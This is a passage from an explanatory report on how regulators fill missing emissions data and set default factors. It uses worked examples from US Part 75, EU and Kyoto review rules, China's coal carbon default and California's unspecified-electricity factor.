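- At 95% or more, the operator fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hour before and the hour after. For a longer gap it uses the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, meaning the value that 90% of those readings didn't exceed.
- From 90% to 95%, the average of the neighbouring hours is available only for gaps of up to eight hours. Beyond that the operator uses the 95th percentile.
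- From 80% to 90%, it uses the highest value in the last 720 valid hours, even for a gap of one hour.
- Below 80%, it uses the maximum potential concentration, a ceiling for the unit that doesn't depend on recent readings.

In the first two bands, if the average of the neighbouring hours is higher than the percentile, the operator must use that average.

### One 30-hour gap in each band

Suppose the CO2 monitor at a coal-fired unit fails for 30 hours while the flow monitor keeps working. The flow is steady, and each percentage point of CO2 in the chimney gas corresponds to emissions of 40 tonnes an hour. The true concentration during the gap is 11%, the same as in the hours on either side, so the unit emits 440 tonnes an hour, or 13,200 tonnes over the gap. Over the previous 720 hours the readings averaged 11% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the highest was 12.5%. The maximum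 potential concentration is 14%.

| Monitor data availability | Value used for each missing hour | CO2 concentration | Reported (tonnes) | Above the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile | 11.6% | 13,920 | 720 (5%) |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile | 11.8% | 14,160 | 960 (7%) |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent value | 12.5% | 15,000 | 1,800 (14%) |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential value | 14.0% | 16,800 | 3,600 (27%) |

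At the €75 price used in the European examples, the excess would cost €54,000 in the top band and €270,000 in the bottom one. The gap could also span two bands. If availability was 95.2% when the monitor failed, it would fall below 95% after about 18 hours, and the 95th percentile would apply to the remaining hours.

In the top band, an operator that gets the monitor working within 24 hours reports the true figure and pays nothing extra. If the repair takes 25 hours, the 90th percentile applies to the whole gap, which adds 600 tonnes and costs €45,000. No other hour of delay costs nearly as much, so an operator with a reliable monitor has a strong reason to finish the repair within a day.

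The EU formula would give 12% for every missing hour, or 14,400 tonnes, if the yearly average and spread matched the recent readings. That falls between the second and third American bands. The European rule therefore adds more tonnes than the American one for a monitor that fails occasionally and fewer for one that fails often. Over a full year of operation, the American rule would add nothing for a monitor with 96% availability and only short gaps, while the European rule would add about 14,000 tonnes. At 85% availability, the American rule would add about 79,000 tonnes and the European one about 53,000. At 75%, they would add about 263,000 and 88,000.

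Because availability covers the past year of operation, a bad month makes each later gap more expensive until that month drops out of the calculation. An operator can avoid this by installing a certified backup monitor. According to the eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, the backup's readings replace the missing ones as measured and count as valid hours. As in the earlier comparison, the operator weighs the cost of measuring, here the cost of a spare instrument, against the saving from avoiding the default.

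An operator in the top band could switch off a reliable monitor before a dirty day, switch it back on afterwards and report the average of the clean hours before and after. Part 75 limits this in two ways. For gas flow, which rises with output, the operator must use past readings from times when the unit was running at a similar load. The plant records its electricity output separately, so switching off the flow monitor on a busy day gains little. For SO2, the scrubber, the equipment that removes the gas, could break down while the monitor is off. The operator must therefore keep records showing that the scrubber worked properly in each missing hour. Without them, the operator must report the maximum potential concentration, however good the monitor's availability, unless a certified monitor at the scrubber's inlet supplies a reading.

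A gap may also be discovered only after the fact. Part 75 requires regular accuracy tests, and data from a monitor that fails one no longer count as valid. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2006) describes testing contractors who performed a test incorrectly and told the plant weeks later, leaving the owner with weeks of expensive substitute data. The EPA responded by supporting efforts to certify the testers.

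### The milder reporting rule

The EPA uses a less strict rule for its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which collects emissions data from many industries under separate regulations, Part 98. The section on fuel combustion, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Procedures for estimating missing data* (2025), requires operators to replace a missing fuel property, such as carbon content, with the average of the values before and after the gap. For missing CO2 concentration, gas flow or fuel use, they must supply the "best available estimate" based on data such as steam production and operating hours, and record how they made it. Power plants that already follow Part 75 must keep using its stricter procedures.

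For the 30-hour gap, the Part 98 estimate would be about 13,200 tonnes, whatever the monitor's history. This approach is reasonable for a programme that gathers statistics and doesn't itself charge for emissions, since a deliberate overestimate would distort the statistics. It becomes a weakness if a later law uses the same figures to charge for emissions.

The programme's future is uncertain. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 source categories. Gas distributors would stop reporting, and the other nine segments of the oil and gas industry would be exempt until reporting year 2034. No industry would have to report its 2025 emissions under the proposal (EPA, 2025). EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for those reports from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and changed nothing else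 in the rule. An interim rule of 8 October then moved it to 10 March 2027, according to EPA's *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027* (2026). At that point the EPA was still considering comments on the proposal, so the reporting duty remained in law, but operators had not yet had to submit their 2025 reports.

### Did the steps improve monitoring?

Schakenbach and colleagues, who worked at the EPA, acknowledge that the steps make operators over-report, which gives them a strong incentive to maintain their monitors. They credit the strict testing and substitution rules for accurate data and a compliance rate of about 99%. In ten years the agency had only nine enforcement cases related to monitoring. They also cite a report to Congress by several federal agencies, which reached the same conclusion about the incentive the substitution rules create.

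The 99% is a compliance rate, not monitor data availability. An operator whose monitor worked only 70% of the time could comply fully by reporting the maximum potential value for the missing hours and surrendering enough allowances. We therefore can't infer from high compliance how many hours the monitors missed.

Even a high availability rate would not necessarily show that the rule had improved the monitors. Schakenbach and colleagues explain that the EPA set the cut-off points from historical data on how reliable these types of monitor were, so typical monitors may already have been able to reach 95%.

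Other incentives operated at the same time. In 2004, an owner who didn't hold enough allowances faced an automatic penalty of $2,963 per ton, while the highest auction bid for an allowance was $300. The owners of four units, out of 3,391, paid about $1.4 million for 465 tons that they could have covered for $139,500 at that bid. The EPA also checked each plant's electronic data every quarter and sent auditors to some sites. Operators with very accurate monitors had to test them only once a year instead of twice. The programme's record is good evidence that a regulator can apply punitive substitution rules to thousands of units without many disputes, but the other incentives make it hard to tell how much those rules contributed to the quality of the data.

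### When gaps cost nothing

Some American air-quality monitors operate under almost the opposite rule. State and local agencies use these monitors to measure the air that people breathe and show whether their areas meet federal standards. A county that fails faces expensive controls on its factories, so the agency has an interest in low readings. The EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its required samples in a quarter and ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that they were as clean as the recorded ones.

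*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests whether monitors miss more samples when agencies expect dirty air. The idea came from the September 2013 closure of two of the three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey. A nearby fine-particle monitor in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around the resulting traffic jams, its longest gap since installation. An EPA investigation attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

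Agencies issue public alerts when they forecast bad air, so Mu and colleagues used the alerts to identify days when an agency expected high readings. For the fire station monitor, they examined 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, with the 30 days on either side of each. The monitor normally collected 88% of its data. On the day of an alert and the day before, the rate fell by 28.6 percentage points, or about a third. To test whether the drop could be due to chance, they moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times and measured the change each time. Only 1.4% of the random sets produced as large a change, in either direction, over the week around the alert.

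They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015, and found clusters of monitors that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties already failing a federal standard were 64% more likely to show the pattern than monitors in other counties of the same state, as one would expect if agencies were skipping days to avoid penalties.

The evidence from Mu and colleagues can't establish intent. EPA staff suggested to them that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that any such maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks. They also found that weather data couldn't predict which days would be missing, which counts against the idea that bad weather both stops the equipment and raises pollution. Whatever the motive, the remaining data make the air look cleaner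 than it was. The study was designed to pick out suspicious monitors, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Most of the monitors it tested did not stand out.

Mu and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with estimates from other monitors within 20 miles, giving the nearest the most weight. For fine particles, this method explained 81.4% of the variation on days with real readings. At the suspicious monitors, the estimates exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the annual standard, on 23% of the missing days they covered. Filling gaps this way removes most of the benefit of hiding a bad day without penalising an agency whose monitor broke. But the method could supply only 38.6% of the missing values, because the rest had no other working monitor close enough. The researchers' revised abstract adds remote sensing as another possible remedy.

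Gap-filling rules are less useful when the regulator decides not to measure. Some air-quality monitors run on a published schedule, once every six days. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that air in these areas was significantly worse on unmonitored days, mainly because pollution fell temporarily on monitored ones. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. These gaps came from the schedule, not from failed instruments or skipped samples, so a punitive figure for the other five days would penalize areas for following it. Daily measurement, or a schedule that cities can't predict, would address the problem more directly.

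The suspicious air monitors differ from the power plants, which had 99% compliance, in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of making gaps costly. Private companies run the power plants' monitors and government agencies run the air monitors, and EPA officials told Mu and colleagues that they worry much less about cheating by governments. Part 75 also relies on automatic recording, a penalty of thousands of dollars per ton and frequent audits. The air-monitoring study supports the narrower conclusion that some organisations lose data selectively when a gap costs them nothing, but it doesn't show how large a penalty would stop them.

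Part 75's thresholds allow a better test. An operator with a reliable monitor is penalized much more for a 25-hour gap than for a 24-hour one, although the two failures are otherwise almost identical. If the penalty makes operators repair monitors faster, the hourly records should contain unusually many gaps that end just before the 24-hour limit and unusually few that end just after it. Monitors with 90% to 95% availability should show the same pattern at eight hours. Monitors with 80% to 90% availability should not show it at either point, because gap length doesn't affect the value used for them.

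## When a reviewer replaces the reported figure

An operator that fills gaps in its data still calculates its own annual emissions total. But under Article 70 of the EU's monitoring regulation, the national authority estimates all or part of that total when the operator's report is missing, unverified or not compliant with the regulation.

### The authority's estimate in the EU

The European Commission's 2013 guide to these estimates distinguishes four cases:

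- No verified report arrives by the deadline. Usually the operator forgot to send it or the verifier hadn't finished.
- The verifier rejects the report. The operator may have used a method that the regulation forbids, neglected to calibrate its main gas meter, or given the verifier too little evidence to reach an opinion.
- The verifier approves the report but lists small errors that the operator hasn't corrected. The authority assesses them and makes an estimate where appropriate.
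- The verifier approves the report, but the authority later finds that it breaks the regulation, for example because data for one fuel are missing.

When a report is late, the authority ordinarily uses the operator's data and adds no safety margin. The margin compensates for uncertainty about the tonnes emitted, and lateness doesn't make a reliable meter reading less certain. A government that wants reports on time therefore needs a separate penalty for lateness.

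Some operators don't report because they have gone bankrupt. The Commission points out that a bankrupt operator's plant may have run for only part of the year, at a very low level, or not at all. Suppose the gas-fired plant that normally emits 672,000 tonnes a year closed at the end of March, after emitting 168,000. An authority that assumed a normal year would overestimate emissions by 504,000 tonnes. At €75 per tonne, that would add €37.8 million to the debts of a company that can't pay them. A high figure is meant to change an operator's behaviour, which it can't do once the operator has closed.

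A plant may also have no monitoring plan because nobody realised it belonged in the system. Its whole record is then a data gap, but it may still have usable data, such as fuel invoices.

The Commission recommends that the authority take five steps:

1. Establish how far the problem extends, and limit the estimate to the fuel or measurement affected.
2. Ask the operator for more information, such as readings from a substitute meter or stored samples of a fuel that still needs analysis.
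3. Assess the risk of error, starting from the operator's and the verifier's own risk assessments.
4. Decide whether to visit the site.
5. Choose an estimation method and a safety margin, using the same methods that operators use for their own gaps.

The first step can matter more than the size of the margin. If the gas plant's meter was unreliable only in June, a 2% margin on that month adds 1,120 tonnes and costs €84,000. The same margin on the whole year adds 13,440 tonnes and costs about €1 million. Operators therefore have a good reason to keep calibration records, since proving when the fault began and ended avoids most of the cost. The second step is the weakest, because the operator will volunteer evidence that lowers the estimate and may withhold the rest.

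### Adjusting a country's inventory

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, applied a similar method to whole countries. Industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012, the first commitment period, and reported their emissions each year in a national inventory, which international teams of experts reviewed. The treaty's accounting has since wound down. According to the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention under which countries negotiated the treaty, a team reviewed Greece's closing report for the second commitment period in February 2024.

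Review teams could replace a country's figure, or "adjust" it, only if the inventory was incomplete, the inventory departed from the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), or the country hadn't explained the figure well enough for the team to check it. UNFCCC Decision 20/CMP.1 sets out these rules and describes adjustments as an incentive to submit complete and accurate inventories.

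Countries could correct their figures before the review team adjusted them. The team had to send its list of problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, and the country then had six weeks to respond, with new estimates if necessary. If problems remained, the team had eight weeks to calculate the adjustments and draft its report, and the country had four more weeks to accept or reject them. Unresolved disagreements went to the treaty's Compliance Committee.

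The calculation itself was short:

adjusted estimate = basic estimate × conservativeness factor

For the basic estimate, the team's first choice was the simplest IPCC method, which multiplies activity data by a published default factor. If that was impossible, the team could extrapolate from the country's own past figures, optionally using a related quantity such as population or economic output. The next choice was an estimate based on another gas or source in the same inventory, and the last was an average from similar countries. Under the rules, teams were not to spend time searching for national data that the country hadn't supplied.

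The conservativeness factor depended on how uncertain the estimate was. The UNFCCC sorted uncertainties into five bands and assigned each band a typical value, from 7% to 150%. The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to the 95% standard that the European Commission recommends.

| Uncertainty of the estimate | Typical value | Factor for 2008–2012 | Factor for the base year | Factor for 2008–2012 under a 95% standard |
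|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 7% | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| 10% to 30% | 20% | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| 30% to 50% | 40% | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 50% to 100% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.82 | 1.60 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 1.37 | 0.73 | 2.16 |

The factors assume that the true value follows a log-normal distribution. For 2008 to 2012 they sit at the 75th percentile, so the true figure has a one in four chance of being higher still. For the base year, the earlier year (usually 1990) against which the treaty set each country's target, they sit at the 25th. The published numbers match the formula

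factor = (1 + uncertainty)^0.344

where 0.344 is the distance from the middle of a normal distribution to its 75th percentile, divided by the distance to its 97.5th. The base-year factors are the reciprocals.

If a country gave no estimate of CO2 from its power stations and refineries, reviewers multiplied their own estimate by 1.06. For methane leaks from oil and gas, they multiplied it by 1.37. Neither factor would deter a country that knew its emissions were far above the default. If its gas industry leaked twice as much as the IPCC's method implied, the country would gain by leaving the leaks out of its report and accepting the adjustment. The under-reported leaks in the Permian Basin show that this is a realistic worry.

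Teams were supposed to correct only the faulty part of a calculation. Suppose a country has 2 million dairy cows and reports that each one emits 80 kilograms of methane a year, but can't document the figure. The reviewers accept the number of cows and replace the emission factor. If the default is 100 kilograms, the adjusted factor is

100 × 1.12 = 112 kilograms per cow

Methane from the herd rises from 160,000 tonnes to 224,000. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of CO2, so the national total rises by 1.34 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. A review team could depart from the table if the result was clearly too low or much too high, but it had to justify this in its report.

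Until it filed its inventory for 2012, the country could submit a better estimate for any year from 2008 onwards. If the reviewers accepted the estimate, it replaced the adjusted figure. An adjustment to the base year became permanent once the country's allowance had been set.

### Losing access to emissions trading

Large or repeated adjustments carried a second penalty. Countries could buy and sell emission allowances and earn credits for projects abroad, but only if their inventories met minimum standards. Under Decision 15/CMP.1 of the UNFCCC, a country failed those standards if

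- its inventory was more than six weeks late;
- it left out a source that had made up 7% or more of its emissions;
- adjustments raised its total by more than 7% in any one year;
- the yearly percentages added up to more than 20 over the commitment period; or
- reviewers adjusted the same major source, one responsible for at least 2% of emissions, three years in succession. A country that had asked for help before 2008, and was receiving it, escaped this last rule.

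If the country with the dairy herd reported total emissions of 50 million tonnes a year, the adjustment would add 2.7%. Five such years would add up to 13.4%, so the country would stay within both percentage limits. But the herd accounts for about 6.7% of reported emissions, so the country would lose its access to trading after a third successive adjustment. A country with moderate adjustments every year can still exceed the limit on the running total, since 4.1% a year over five years is enough.

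### How often this happened

UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2010) covers 38 published reviews of the initial reports in which countries set out their base years. Only three raised formal questions about compliance, because the other countries had resolved their problems during the review. An adjustment that a country accepted didn't necessarily raise such a question, so three isn't the number of adjustments. The low number still suggests that countries usually corrected their own figures when a review team objected. The secretariat also described adjustments as time-consuming and said they could make teams miss their deadlines, so reviewers had a reason to prefer corrections too.

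According to *The Desirability of Depoliticization* (Huggins, 2015), the review teams took on a larger role than the treaty had planned for them. They became pivotal in helping countries comply, while countries bypassed the committee branch created for that purpose.

The Compliance Committee found Croatia ineligible for trading in November 2009 and suspended Bulgaria in June 2010. By October 2014 all 37 parties with targets were eligible, according to UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2014). Bulgaria had regained access in February 2011 and Croatia a year later. The status of Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine also last changed in 2012, which suggests that they too had lost access and regained it. Countries did lose access, then, but these cases don't show that the limits on adjustments were the reason, because a country could fail on other grounds, such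 as an inadequate national system for compiling its inventory.

Evidence that the reviews improved the inventories is weaker. Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, estimated from a survey of reviewers and staff that the process took about 4,000 working days a year for some 40 countries. Pulles also compared successive estimates of 2008 emissions and found that most changes, excluding forests and land use, were within the uncertainty the countries reported. Increases were about as common as decreases. If reviewers had been uncovering hidden emissions, most changes should have been increases.

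Review may still have been useful, for two reasons. The comparison for 2008 starts with inventories submitted in 2010, when countries had already been through their initial reviews, so it would miss any earlier improvement. Corrections smaller than the uncertainty can also matter, because a country either meets its target or doesn't. For a country emitting 50 million tonnes, a 2% correction is within the usual uncertainty of 3% to 8%, but the country must still cover the extra million tonnes with allowances. Pulles recommended a cheaper review that passes over small issues in inventories that are sound overall. That would save effort, but countries would then know which errors reviewers weren't going to check.

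### Which way to err

The base-year factors are below 1 because a high base year benefits the country. Its allowance for the five years was

allowance = target percentage × base-year emissions × 5

Japan's target was 94%, so base-year emissions of 1,261 million tonnes gave it an allowance of 5,928 million tonnes. Overstating base-year emissions by one tonne would have given Japan 4.7 more tonnes of allowance, while omitting one tonne from its 2008 inventory would have reduced the allowance it needed by only one tonne.

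Reviewers could therefore only move a figure in the cautious direction. With a default of 100 kilograms of methane per cow, the adjusted factor was 112 for 2008 to 2012 and 89 for the base year:

| Rejected figure | If used for 2008–2012 | If used for the base year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kg per cow | rises to 112 | stays at 80 |
| 120 kg per cow | stays at 120 | falls to 89 |

This can be harsh on a country that made the same mistake in both periods. Suppose the true figure was always 100 kilograms per cow, the herd never changed, and the target was 92% of base-year emissions. With an accurate inventory, the country would have an allowance of 92 and emissions of 100, a shortfall of 8. If it reported 80 in both periods and reviewers replaced only the later figure with 112, its allowance would be 73.6 and its shortfall 38.4, nearly five times too large. Had neither figure been corrected, the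 two errors would almost have cancelled out. The country could prevent this by correcting its base year during the initial review, so the rule put the most pressure on countries to fix errors where they had the largest effect.

The EU's rules on free allowances reverse the direction of a conservative estimate when the quantity is a factory's output. Factories in many industries receive some allowances free, in proportion to their past output, so an operator gains from overstating it. The European Commission's *Guidance on Monitoring and Reporting in Relation to the Free Allocation Rules* (2019) therefore treats an estimate as conservative if it doesn't overstate output. An operator fills a gap in its output data by subtracting two standard deviations or taking the lowest past value, whereas for a gap in its emissions data it would add two standard deviations or take the highest.

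One lost record may therefore need two replacement values. Suppose a cement works calculates its emissions from its output of clinker, the intermediate product from which it makes cement, and loses a month of that data. Its best estimate is 80,000 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 5,000. It should use 90,000 tonnes in its emissions report and 70,000 in its application for free allowances, so that it is unlikely to understate its emissions or receive too many allowances.

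The Commission also warns against excessive caution, because systematic errors in either direction undermine the accuracy that the rules require. Its definition treats a high figure as the cautious one for the emissions that a factory attributes to each product, just as it does for annual emissions reports. But the EU also uses the product figures to update its benchmarks, the emissions per tonne of product on which free allocation depends. A higher figure could raise the benchmark and give the whole industry more free allowances, in which case the low figure would be the cautious one.

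Before choosing a default, then, a regulator should ask who gains if the figure is wrong, and set it against that party:

| Quantity | What a higher figure does for the reporter | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in a year being judged | increases what it must pay | high |
| Emissions in the base year | enlarges its allowance | low |
| Carbon absorbed by forests and soils in a year being judged | earns it more credit | low |
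| Past output used for free allocation | earns it more free allowances | low |

The conservative direction can change when a regulator uses an existing figure for a new purpose, such as setting a limit on AI development relative to past compute, so it has to be checked for each purpose.

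## Standard emission factors used in place of measurement

Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol used published default factors only after a country had failed to justify its own figure. Regulators also publish default factors for routine use by operators that have never measured a quantity and may not intend to. How high such a default is set largely determines which operators keep using it.

The EU's monitoring regulation contains several of these defaults, and some are much more cautious than others. A cement works on the lowest data-quality tier assumes that each tonne of clinker releases 0.525 tonnes of CO2, which is close to a typical value. An airline that can't document the biofuel in its tanks may assume that all its fuel is fossil, which is the worst case.

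If an airline burns 1,000 tonnes of jet fuel containing 10% biofuel, treating all of it as fossil gives about 3,160 tonnes of CO2. Documenting that the biofuel is sustainable removes 316 tonnes from the total, worth €23,700 at €75 per tonne, so the airline has a reason to keep its purchase records. An airline that bought no biofuel loses nothing by using the default. The default clinker factor, however, can discourage measurement. A cement works whose clinker releases 0.50 tonnes of CO2 per tonne would pay less after a laboratory analysis, but one whose clinker releases 0.54 would pay more. The EU's tier requirements limit this problem for large plants.

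### China's default for untested coal

China's national carbon market began trading on 16 July 2021 at 48 yuan ($7.40) per tonne of CO2, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (Liu, 2021). It initially covered only power stations. The market includes about 2,200 coal- and gas-fired plants emitting 5 billion tonnes a year, according to *China releases draft allocation plan for power sector for 2023 and 2024* (2024) from ICAP, a forum for governments that run carbon markets. The government allocates allowances to each plant per unit of electricity and heat it produces, so a plant that reports more CO2 for the same output gets no extra allowances and has to buy more.

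China's coal plants calculate their emissions much as European ones do. They multiply the coal burned by its energy per tonne and its carbon per unit of energy, then by 44/12 to convert the carbon to CO2. Plants need to know the weight and energy content of their coal for commercial reasons, but measuring the carbon requires a separate laboratory test, and a plant without one had to use a default. The default is usually quoted as 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, and the government cut it to 0.03085 in 2022. The IPCC's published averages are about 0.0258 for ordinary bituminous coal and 0.0276 for lignite, so both Chinese defaults were well above what most plants would find if they tested.

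Suppose a plant burns 1 million tonnes of bituminous coal a year, with 20 gigajoules in each tonne, and all the carbon burns.

| Carbon content used | Tonnes of carbon per gigajoule | Reported CO2 (million tonnes) | Cost of the excess at 48 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First default | 0.03356 | 2.46 | 27 million yuan |
| Reduced default | 0.03085 | 2.26 | 18 million yuan |
| Laboratory result | 0.0258 | 1.89 | – |

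If a year of sampling and analysis cost 1 million yuan (an invented figure), testing would be worthwhile under the first default for any plant that burns more than about 37,000 tonnes of coal a year. Under the reduced default, the threshold is about 56,000 tonnes. Few power stations burn less than that, so the cut should have changed very few plants' decisions, even though it reduced the reward for testing by a third.

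A lower default also has advantages. If plants responsible for a tenth of the 5 billion reported tonnes burned ordinary coal but used the first default, the national total would be about 115 million tonnes too high. Those plants would pay for emissions they did not produce, perhaps only because they were slow to find a laboratory.

When a plant replaces the first default with a laboratory result of 0.0258, its reported emissions per unit of electricity fall by 23%, although it burns the same coal. Unless the government lowers the benchmark for free allocation, the plant ends up with spare allowances to sell. S&P Global (2022) reported in November that the environment ministry had proposed tighter benchmarks for coal plants, and linked the proposal to wider adoption of carbon accounting systems. The proposal is weak evidence that plants were moving from defaults to measurements, because more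 efficient plants would also justify tighter benchmarks.

A high default also makes a forged laboratory report worth up to 27 million yuan a year to the sample plant. In March 2022 the ministry publicly accused several consultancies and laboratories of falsifying emissions data, including coal test reports. Xue reported in the South China Morning Post that the ministry has also issued detailed guidelines on how to verify coal consumption, carbon content and energy content. Cutting the default reduces the reward for forgery by a third, but it also reduces the reward for honest testing. Better checks seem more useful, because they avoid that drawback and make forgery more likely to be caught.

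### Unspecified electricity in California

California has the opposite problem, because its default is too low for the dirtiest producers. Since 2013 its cap-and-trade program has required electricity importers to buy permits for the emissions associated with their imports, according to IEMAC (2022), an advisory committee that reviews the program. Nobody can trace electricity through the grid to a particular power station, so the rules rely on contracts. An importer that can document which plant it bought from reports that plant's emissions. For all other imports, called "unspecified", it reports 0.428 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per megawatt-hour (MWh).

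The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), explains how it arrived at this number in its *Analysis of the Default Emissions Factor for the Reporting of Unspecified Electricity* (2026). It wanted the emission rate of marginal plants, the ones that produce more when California buys more. Staff began with 2006 to 2008 data for the power plants of the western grid outside California and New Mexico. They kept plants with a capacity factor below 60%, meaning that they produced less than 60% of what they could have produced at full power all year. They dropped wind, solar and hydroelectric plants, and plants with contracts that require the buyer to take their power. They also dropped every coal plant, reasoning that coal plants don't adjust their output to demand. They then divided the remaining plants' total emissions by their total output. The result is roughly the emission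 rate of a gas-fired plant.

In 2024 CARB repeated the calculation with data from 2017 to 2022 and got 0.440, so in January 2026 it proposed no change. When CARB also included the coal plants and combined heat and power plants with capacity factors below 60%, the result rose by 20% to 50%, to between 0.51 and 0.64. CARB concluded that the choice of a 60% cut-off has little effect, about 5%, but its own figures give 0.48 for a 40% cut-off, which is 9% above 0.440.

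The marginal rate is a reasonable estimate of how much one more imported megawatt-hour adds to emissions. It would also be a fair emission factor for unspecified power if sellers ended up in that category by chance. But sellers and importers can choose whether to specify the source, and their choice depends on how the plant's emission rate compares with 0.428.

A coal plant emits roughly 1 tonne of CO2 per MWh. Suppose it sells 1 million MWh to California when a permit for one tonne costs $30. The importer needs $30 million of permits if it names the plant, but only $12.8 million if it buys the power as unspecified. The importer and the generator can share the $17.2 million difference without changing anything at the plant. For a wind farm selling the same amount, naming the source saves $12.8 million. The gain from disclosure in the earlier formula is therefore positive for wind and negative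 for coal.

Raising the default to 0.64, the top of CARB's range, would still leave the coal plant $10.7 million better off as an unspecified source. The advantage disappears only when the default reaches the plant's own emission rate.

### Swapping contracts

Utilities can also avoid the charge by exchanging suppliers, which a higher default wouldn't prevent. Suppose a utility in Oregon buys power from a dam, and one in California buys the same amount from a coal plant in Utah. If they exchange suppliers, California's reported emissions fall by 1 million tonnes for every million MWh. Every power station runs as before, so total emissions don't change. Economists call this resource shuffling or reshuffling, and they use the same terms for sales of coal power under the default.

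The swap works without the unspecified category, as long as the rest of the western grid has enough clean power to cover what California imports. A punitive default would even encourage it by giving importers more reason to replace unspecified purchases with documented hydropower. In the simulation of Brazilian steel, clean mills likewise exported while dirty ones supplied the home market.

Reguant, Fowlie and Petersen (2021) simulated the electricity market under several border charges that differ in how they assess the carbon intensity of imports. They found significant potential for emissions to move out of state through reshuffling. They also describe a conflict between accurate accounting, market efficiency and concerns about trade protectionism. Protectionism is an obvious objection to a coal-level default, because an importer buying ordinary mixed grid power would probably pay more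 than twice what the power's emissions justify.

One alternative is to charge every import at the same rate. Neither kind of reshuffling would then be profitable, but clean generators outside California would lose their reward for being clean. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, cite a modelling study by Xu and Hobbs in which a uniform rate is more efficient than rates for individual plants, provided the regulator keeps adjusting it to the marginal plants outside California. The default would then no longer serve to make generators disclose their emissions, only to get the average right.

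### How much emissions moved

Lo Prete and colleagues estimated leakage, the increase in emissions outside California as a percentage of the reduction inside it. At 100% leakage, the program only moves emissions out of California.

The first of their two methods simulated the western electricity market using the program's actual rules and market data from 2013 to 2016. It predicted leakage of 96% in 2013 and 83% in 2016.

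The second used records of how power plants actually ran. Lo Prete and colleagues compared coal plants and efficient gas plants on the western grid with plants of the same type on the eastern and Texas grids, where California's program should have little effect. They matched plants by how heavily they ran in the morning, afternoon, evening and night in 2009 and 2010, before the program began, and measured how the two groups diverged afterwards. Other factors, such as changes in regional demand, could also have caused the groups to diverge, so they allowed for some of these effects and reported ranges instead of single figures.

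| Year | Leakage in the simulation | Leakage consistent with plant records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 96% | 41% to 218% |
| 2016 | 83% | 17% to 177% |

Under the assumptions Lo Prete and colleagues made, the plant records rule out zero leakage in both years, but they don't establish much more. A leakage rate of 17% would mean that most of California's reduction was real, while a rate above 100% would mean that the program increased total emissions. The simulation's results fall inside the ranges, but many other results would too.

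These estimates do not isolate the effect of the 0.428 default either, because leakage also occurs when a California gas plant that has to buy permits loses business to a competitor in Arizona. Lo Prete and colleagues say only that the plant records are consistent with some reshuffling.

Lo Prete and colleagues note that CARB attributed the recent fall in California's power-sector emissions mainly to imports, which are the part of the total that reshuffling can distort. In *Resource Shuffling in the Electricity Sector* (2020), whose charts cover 2013 to 2017, CARB cites a real cause, an 8% fall in total imports as California built and used more renewable power of its own. A fall in the quantity of imports is harder to fake than a fall in their carbon intensity. But when an importer reports cleaner power, the report looks the same whether a coal plant closed or its power just went to another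 customer.

IEMAC expects the potential for leakage to grow as permit prices rise. At a permit price of $30, a coal generator gains about $17 per MWh by selling its power as unspecified, and at $60 it would gain about $34.

### California's countermeasures

The state banned reshuffling, but later suspended enforcement because of a potential conflict with federal regulation of wholesale electricity markets. Such a ban is also hard to apply, because a utility may have good commercial reasons for changing suppliers.

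A 2006 law, Senate Bill 1368, partly serves the same purpose. It bars companies that supply electricity to California's consumers from signing long-term contracts with baseload plants (those designed to run at least 60% of the time) that exceed an emissions standard. This rules out new long-term contracts with coal plants but doesn't stop short-term purchases of unspecified power.

Lo Prete and colleagues suggest limiting importers' use of the default. For example, an importer might have to show that it couldn't identify the source, or might be allowed to use the default for only a small share of its imports. This would address coal power sold as unspecified power without raising the charge on everyone who buys from the general pool, but importers could still swap contracts.

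### Worst-case assumptions for aircraft

Aircraft warm the climate through more than CO2. Their engines also emit nitrogen oxides, soot and water vapour, and in cold, humid air they leave contrails, which are trails of ice cloud that can trap heat. Since 1 January 2025, the EU has required airlines to monitor these "non-CO2 effects" for each jet flight and convert them into CO2 equivalent, but they don't yet have to surrender allowances for them.

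Few airlines have a complete record of every input. The EU's 2024 amendment to its monitoring regulation therefore sets default values and requires that using them "shall always result in higher CO2(e) per flight" than monitored data would give.

| Missing information | What the airline must assume |
|---|---|
| Engine model | A conservative choice of engine, listed for each aircraft type |
| Aircraft mass, take-off mass and load | The aircraft carries its maximum payload |
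| Aromatic compounds in the fuel | 25% by volume |
| Sulphur in the fuel | 0.3% by mass |
| Naphthalene in the fuel | 3% by volume |

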